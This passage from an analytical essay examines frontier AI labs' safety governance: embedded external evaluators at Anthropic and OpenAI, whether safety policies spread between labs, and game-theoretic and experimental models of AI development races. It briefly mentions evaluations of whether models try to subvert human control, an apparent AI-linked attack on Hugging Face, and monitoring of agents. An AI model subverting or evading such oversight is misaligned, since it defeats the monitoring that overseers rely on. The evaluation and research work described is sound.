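Anonymous sources cannot show how many of their colleagues agree with them, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the account of the models in its reply. The sources also describe much the same situation at both companies, although Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that its leaders took the difficulty of controlling AI seriously enough.

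Staff who understand the dangers could act as a check on their employers if they are free to speak up. Only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy.

### Who checks the lab

Even a frontier lab that calls itself careful generally writes its own safety policy, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety, according to the Future of Life Institute. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who besides the executives could halt a release. Governments occasionally overrule a company's judgement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with added safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

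The companies have responded by letting independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

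Evaluators working inside a lab can see things that outside testers miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can also check whether its monitoring covers everywhere it uses a model, and how staff respond to a warning.

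The competition that makes outside checks necessary also limits what evaluators can tell the public. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible concern, and METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

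OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

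Karpf doubts that voluntary inspection can work. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors, and they can call on heavy fines. Karpf thinks AI evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, because evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

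METR guards against part of this by refusing payment for its assessments, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. In its report on that investigation, METR also writes that it was aware, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions, but a government inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider that risk.

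An evaluator's findings also cannot make a company change course. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight in real decisions. But evaluators could improve on the index by comparing companies from the inside. METR is best placed to do this because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, it has employee-like access at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, so any comparison would rest on unequal evidence.

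## Whether a leading lab raises its rivals' standards

A lab that is only slightly safer than its competitors could still lower the total risk substantially if they copied its precautions. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this copying. Outsiders can partly check whether it happens, because companies announce their safety policies and their agreements with evaluators on known dates.

### How good practice is supposed to spread

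The process starts when a company adopts a practice that its competitors lack and makes it public. Recruits, customers or journalists then reward the company for it. Competitors see the reward and adopt the practice too, or legislators see that a successful company can follow it and require it of all companies.

A competitor has reason to copy a safety practice when it expects the gains in staff, sales and reputation to outweigh the expense and delay. Practices that are easy to see and take little money or time should therefore spread fastest. A recruit can easily find out whether a company has a safety policy, but can hardly tell from outside whether its engineers follow it. A competitor can thus get much of the benefit by copying only the part that people see.

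Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He compares rivals' growing interest in such practices to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate the effect because nobody directs it.

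He is well placed to observe this, but he names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that it can mislead companies. Candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, leading the company they rejected to overestimate how much recruits care about it. A company that adopts a good precaution because of this mistake is still safer, but it may drop it if hiring doesn't improve.

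### Written safety policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It promised stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes for the race to the top and says they came "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, eleven companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026, and many had modelled their frameworks on its policy.

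Governments were also pressing labs to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to do so before its first AI summit, in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul, companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, released on 21 May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed there to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Google DeepMind's framework had appeared four days before the commitments, so the summit may have influenced it as much as Anthropic did. The next nine companies to publish all did so after the Seoul summit.

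METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had promised at a summit to publish a safety policy but had still not done so, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). METR had helped develop the idea of such policies and promoted it in 2023, so another company might have adopted one first if Anthropic had not.

These explanations are hard to separate, because the governments at Seoul asked for a kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown to be workable. California, New York and the European Union later wrote similar requirements into their rules, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those rules. Anthropic probably made the policies appear sooner and influenced their content. It is less likely that the industry would have had no such policies without Anthropic.

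Competitors copied the idea of having a safety policy more readily than they copied the best practices in each other's policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%.

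One criterion was whether the company had an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it had documented such a role in detail. Three other companies scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Appointing a risk officer costs a large company very little, and Anthropic's policy had been public for more than two years, so cost and secrecy can't explain why so few companies followed its example.

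Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic says that some other companies now use classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content) against biological weapons, much like those it introduced in May 2025. If so, they copied a working safeguard. But the written policies often say that a company "may consider" an action, which makes it hard to show that the company broke its word. California law may even encourage companies to promise less, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

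### Evaluators inside the labs

The use of embedded evaluators spread much faster. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

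Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, according to Mowshowitz, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have done nothing without Anthropic's pledge. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI in July, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) presents Altman's promise in the context of the alarm that followed. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

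The practice had also been growing for years. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, in 2023. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March, METR (2026) also described a test of how Anthropic monitors its agents, and invited other developers to arrange similar exercises. Anthropic's pledge in September therefore raised the standard for a practice that its main rivals had already begun to accept.

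OpenAI changed the practice when it adopted it. Ten days after Altman's pledge, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had chosen four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. The agreements OpenAI then signed are narrower than Anthropic's with METR.

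| Evaluator | Company | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people |
| METR | OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run, with a study of monitoring to follow |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
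| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any request for more access. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, since Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, long before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will still receive the full findings.

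Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. These limits matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027.

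So OpenAI copied some of the substance as well as the form, but delivered much less than Altman had promised. Anthropic's version also has flaws, since the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the November report. Still, the pledge gave OpenAI's critics a standard, "employee-like access", to judge it by. Without Anthropic's example, six weeks of access to a handful of models might have seemed generous.

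### Whether weakening spreads too

If companies copy a leader's precautions, they may also copy its decisions to loosen them. A looser policy should spread more easily than a stricter one, because it saves a company time and money immediately, even if no recruits or customers reward it. A company that loosens its policy after a respected leader does also avoids the embarrassment of going first.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the public reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later criticized weakened pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such weakening is what one would expect if the retreat had spread, but it doesn't show that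 those companies were following Anthropic.

Some of the loosening was older. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover cases where another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. This order is consistent with OpenAI copying Anthropic, but OpenAI faced the same competitive pressure and could have added the exception independently. By December 2025 Stelling and colleagues had found several companies measuring their risk against their competitors'. They warned that this could let standards fall collectively.

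In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at similar cost. If every developer made the same promise, an improvement at one would commit the others to trying to match it. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to adopt the promise.

The evidence that labs follow one another in loosening safety policies is suggestive at best, but it is not much weaker than the evidence that they follow one another in strengthening them. In both cases, several companies moved the same way within a year or two, but they also faced the same governments and the same market. Someone who credits Anthropic with the spread of safety policies should be equally willing to suspect that its retreat led other labs to loosen theirs.

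### Two races at once

On 2 December 2026, Mowshowitz objected that even if good practice spreads from Anthropic to its competitors, Anthropic's race to superintelligence spreads to them as well.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent, moderately cautious operation can reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level, because otherwise persuading everyone to operate that way would not be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But if Anthropic's standard is as inadequate as he believes, a rival that speeds up to meet it may become more dangerous.

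The policy scores partly support him, since the best of the twelve earned only about a third of the marks. Amodei could answer that lifting every company from 18% to 34% would still be a real gain. That would be true if the companies became more careful without also moving much faster. The improvement would also help less with problems that no company yet knows how to solve, because a leading lab would have no safeguards for its rivals to copy.

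Amodei thinks a leading lab can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but he concedes that the race to the top also works when a lab is behind. Mowshowitz takes this concession to mean that a careful lab could have much of that influence without leading.

Whether a lab does more good in first place than in second depends on how much more it influences its rivals there and how much more it speeds them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab in first place lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points through its example but raises it by four by speeding up its rivals. In second place, its example lowers the risk by only three points, but speeding up its rivals adds only one. The lab then does more good in second place, where it lowers the risk by two points overall instead of one. If its example in first place lowered the risk by seven points, leading would be better. A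 lab close behind the leader might add more than one point, though, because it gives the leader a reason to hurry.

The two cases offer a little evidence on whether a lab's position in the race affects how rivals respond. Anthropic was trailing OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model available, when it published its first policy in 2023, yet OpenAI had a similar framework within three months. When Anthropic made its pledge about evaluators in 2026, Karpf judged that it was winning the race, and OpenAI matched the pledge within days. The faster response fits Amodei's view, but OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack, and it delivered less than it had pledged. A lead may therefore bring a quicker response, but Anthropic did not need one to start a practice that spread across the industry.

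A lab does need to be close to the frontier to raise its rivals' standards. Candidates will turn down OpenAI over a safety practice only if they have another job they want, and customers will leave only if another model can do the work. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. That argument is persuasive only if the company is a serious competitor, because if a small lab years behind the frontier adopted every known safeguard, the leaders could reply that it had nothing to lose.

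A lab can therefore take part in the race to the top without being first, provided it stays near the frontier. It could let a rival have the best model for a few months, as long as its own models still attracted staff and customers. It is less certain whether rivals would copy a practice that slowed them down much. Publishing a policy or hosting evaluators barely slows a company down, but a rival that copied a long delay in training would give up some of its ability to compete.

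## What happens when every lab reasons this way

A lab that knows what its rivals will do can use the break-even condition to judge whether racing lowers the total risk. But its rivals are making the same judgement, based on what they expect it to do. If the labs distrust each other, they can all have a sound reason to speed up and still end up in more danger by their own estimates.

### Two labs that distrust each other

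Suppose two labs are equally close to building powerful AI. Each thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it leads and 40% if its rival leads. At their present pace, each has a 50% chance of leading, so each puts the overall risk at 30%.

A lab that speeds up alone will lead 80% of the time. Rushing makes its system more dangerous, so the risk when it leads rises to 25%. By its own estimate, the total risk is now 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40%, or 28%. That is two points lower than before, so a lab that cares only about preventing a catastrophe should speed up.

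The rival reasons the same way. If both speed up, each again leads half the time, but now each puts the risk at 25% if it leads and 45% if its rival does, for a total of 35%. Slowing down alone would make matters worse, because the hurried rival would then lead 80% of the time and the total would be 40%. These are one lab's estimates of the total risk, and the other lab's are identical:

| The lab's choice | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
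|---|---|---|
| Keep its pace | 30% | 40% |
| Speed up | 28% | 35% |

Speeding up looks safer to each lab whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer the 30% risk they started with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The players are usually selfish, but these labs both want to avoid a catastrophe and disagree only about which of them is more likely to cause one. The race adds five percentage points to the risk whichever lab is right, and also if the two are equally dangerous.

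The numbers are invented. Doubling every risk would also double the incentive to speed up. The total risk would start at 60%, and a lab that sped up alone would lower it to 56%. If both labs sped up, the total would be 70%, and a lab that then slowed down alone would raise it to 80%.

The incentive to race disappears if each lab thinks its own system is just as dangerous as its rival's, with a 20% risk whoever leads. If one lab speeds up alone, the total risk rises from 20% to 24%, because the lab is only replacing its rival's unhurried work with its own hurried work. If the rival has already sped up, the risk is 24% if the lab keeps its original pace and 25% if it speeds up too.

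Distrust of the rival drives this race, and more fear of AI does not end it by itself. With the other numbers unchanged, a lab gains by speeding up first only if it thinks its rival is at least 13 or 14 points more dangerous than itself. Once the rival is racing, a difference of about four points is enough to keep the lab racing too. If two labs reduced their distrust from 20 points to 10, they could keep a truce, but they would not stop a race they had already begun.

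A lab's fear of its own haste has a different effect. If speeding up added more than 7.5 points to a lab's own risk, instead of five, neither lab would want to speed up first. But a lab would drop out of a race alone only if speeding up added more than 30 points.

So much distrust may be justified between some real labs but not others. A twenty-point difference would be hard to justify between Anthropic and OpenAI, which received equal grades for existential safety. But people founded several of these companies because they distrusted an earlier one, so the leaders' estimates may differ by more than an outsider's would.

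### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled an AI race before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the model, each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

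In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values building a successful AI at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. They call e enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. By cutting its safety slightly, a team gains a little more chance of winning, and the gain is worth s × e ÷ μ for each unit of safety it gives up. The cost is the extra danger in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in n when there are n teams. The two balance when

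s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and if that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it by cutting its own further. The winner's safety then equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. In this model, a smaller lead makes disaster more likely, and the leading American labs now often match one another's models within weeks or months.

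The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for a few sample cases:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The danger falls when skill matters more relative to precautions, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. It also falls when teams care less about who wins. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

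Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand. A team that knows its position can work out how many precautions it has to give up. They acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

Enmity is a dislike of losing, and a team can have a lot of it without thinking its rival is careless. Musk's fear that Google would use AI to rule the world and Amodei's fear of an authoritarian victory are both enmity in this sense. A lab that accepts the stay-at-the-frontier argument might have no enmity. It could be glad for a rival to build safe AI and still race, like the two labs above, because it expects the rival's AI to be unsafe.

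The two motives call for different remedies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds to this model a promise that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner must give away half, and the companies consider the money spent on those causes a loss, but only a fifth as bad as a disaster, the gap between winning and losing shrinks and enmity falls by about 44%. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, and companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. But a share of the profits would not reassure a lab that expects its rival's system to cause a catastrophe.

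### A prize that only one lab can win

Gan uses a model to put dates on the difference between racing and restraint. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research, and customers. Stronger systems and faster progress are both more dangerous, but knowledge from safety research reduces both dangers. A lab that goes slower knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level.

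In this model, each lab owns a valuable business and competes for commercial leadership, which only one will win. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The labs are equally careful, each putting 5% of its computing power into safety, so none fears a careless rival.

Gan then works out how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. With N labs, the threshold is

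N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly rate at which labs discount later rewards, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab bears only one Nth of the hazard its own speed creates. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the labs would accept a month's delay if it removed at least 0.25%. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the labs would require together.

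| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

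The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would take exactly 18 months, and the 69 months follows from that assumption, so neither duration is a forecast. An agreement that nearly stopped capability research for years is hard to imagine. The case that adds at most a year may be more useful, and it still lowers the risk by 28 points.

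Some of the conclusions still hold if the assumed risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The prize matters less in this case, since removing it closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the original case. Both percentages would be lower if labs already counted the full hazard they create, because the prize and the failure to count that hazard strengthen each other's effects.

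In the table, labs that behave alike are assumed to pose the same total hazard however many there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs. Either way, a founder who starts a new lab because the existing ones seem careless also adds a competitor to the race.

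Extra safety work helps less when labs are racing. When every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, whereas the same safety work under a common rule would leave it at 4%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

Gan also examines what happens when one lab holds back and two rivals respond as suits them best:

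| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Still, a fall from 75% to 57% is large. A defender of the stay-at-the-frontier argument would object that the calculation leaves out their main worry, which is that a less careful lab would take the lead. Gan's labs are all equally careful. If the rivals were much more dangerous, one lab's restraint would achieve less and could even raise the risk.

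The rivals' reaction is also uncertain. In Gan's model, a small step back by one lab can make its rivals slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business. With the standard inputs, the step back has no effect on them.

Another way to end this contest would be for every lab to publish all its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which restores part of the advantage of speed. Their publications also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model does not include.

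### Racing when the bet is a bad one

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and each shifts towards speed as the number of competitors grows. Up to a critical number of firms, they expect a net gain from building artificial general intelligence. Beyond that number, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss.

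In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had competed, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". As in the stay-at-the-frontier argument, the firm assumes that others will go ahead regardless, but it competes because it wants to win and doesn't claim to be more careful than its rivals.

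An outsider would struggle to tell such a firm from a careful lab. Both would warn the public about AI while spending billions building it, and both might ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab's support for a common rule is therefore weak evidence of its motives, though the rule may be just as useful whatever those motives are.

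Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint. If one firm can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. Gan's model, unlike theirs, fixes each lab's safety work and lets only its speed vary. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that more money and chips always bring the technology sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can pursue both speed and precautions. In that case, restricting everyone's computing power could make the technology less safe.

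Governments may be in a similar position. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts investors will delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China have been accelerating while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan argues that each is trying to pre-empt the other. The research organization RAND built a mathematical model of the international race that was meant to be neutral in the policy debate, and its results also suggest that the incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

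### When danger does restrain a race

Fear can end a race if the competitors fear the speed of development itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate, g, a fraction of full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and it may become more likely the further the firm goes.

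Two firms are pacing if both advance exactly as fast as safety research. An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. They represent the danger of racing with a single hazard rate, λ, and find three cases.

| Hazard from racing | Stable outcomes |
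|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g) × α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half of full speed, the limits on λ are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would rather pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down on its own. In one example, λ is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The firm that slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-seeking firm in the race.

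The two distrustful labs follow the same pattern if haste becomes more dangerous. When speeding up adds fewer than 7.5 points to a lab's own risk, they race. Between 7.5 and 30 points, they may race or hold back together, and above 30 they hold back. In both models, fear restrains the firms when the danger comes from moving too fast. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, whoever owns it, so neither firm can make the world safer by taking the other's place.

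This also qualifies Tan's earlier result that a harm all players share does not affect any player's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reduce the harm by pausing, and each can see whether the other pauses.

Their results are less encouraging when capabilities are already well beyond what safety research can handle. Even firms following the pacing strategy then race, because during a long wait they would lose growth and remain exposed to danger. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains stable at any research speed if the hazard is low enough.

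Secrecy is another obstacle, because a firm that breaks a truce with unreleased models can build up a lead before its rival finds out. When risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, but when risk is high, it can survive any delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and cannot react afterwards, so they use what they know about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Labs that can respond to each other month after month also need information to tell whether the others are keeping to the pace.

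### Races between people and between language models

Experimenters have begun to test how people behave in such races, using a game based on the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that risks a setback wiping out all their gains. In a short race where unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off being safe if the chance of a setback is above 33%. But when simulated players copy whoever is doing well, safe development prevails only above 78%. Between those figures, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves the players worse off.

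In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that simulated players acted unsafely much less often when a few had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators could then influence the whole field through a small minority. But the frontier labs all compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original game.

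Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the game online and analysed 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose each round between Safe, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The risk grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

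Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether their maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose it. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after a rival had done so. The effect of a player's position was less consistent. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first choices. After a player's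 own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, and the evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe behaviour is stronger than the evidence that falling behind provokes it.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the race with seven language models and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model kept to a narrow style of play, while the people varied widely.

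The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind leads players to take risks. But when its instructions described an executive who likes risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often when last (87%) as when leading (84%).

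A model can also play the game without understanding it. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so some of the differences between those models may come from how they read the instructions rather than from strategy.

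Neither experiment closely resembles a contest between AI companies. The human players were strangers competing for £2 in a session of about 20 minutes. They had no staff who might object, no customers or regulators, and no reputation to lose. The rules made Unsafe faster in every round, whereas a real developer cannot be sure that skipping a precaution will save time. The tendency to take risks when a rival does is the finding most likely to carry over, because companies also watch what their rivals get away with, but how strong it would be in a company is unknown.

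The games also leave out the fear behind the stay-at-the-frontier argument. An unsafe winner could ruin only itself, so no player had a reason to stop a careless rival from winning. A test closer to the argument would pay both players only if no disaster occurred, and would lead each to believe the other was more reckless.

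## How fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to cross a red line

A red line rules out weighing the harm of crossing it against the harm of not crossing it. The stay-at-the-frontier argument brings that weighing back, because it counts a careless rival's crossing as a harm that the careful lab could prevent by crossing first.

### From a prohibition to a milestone

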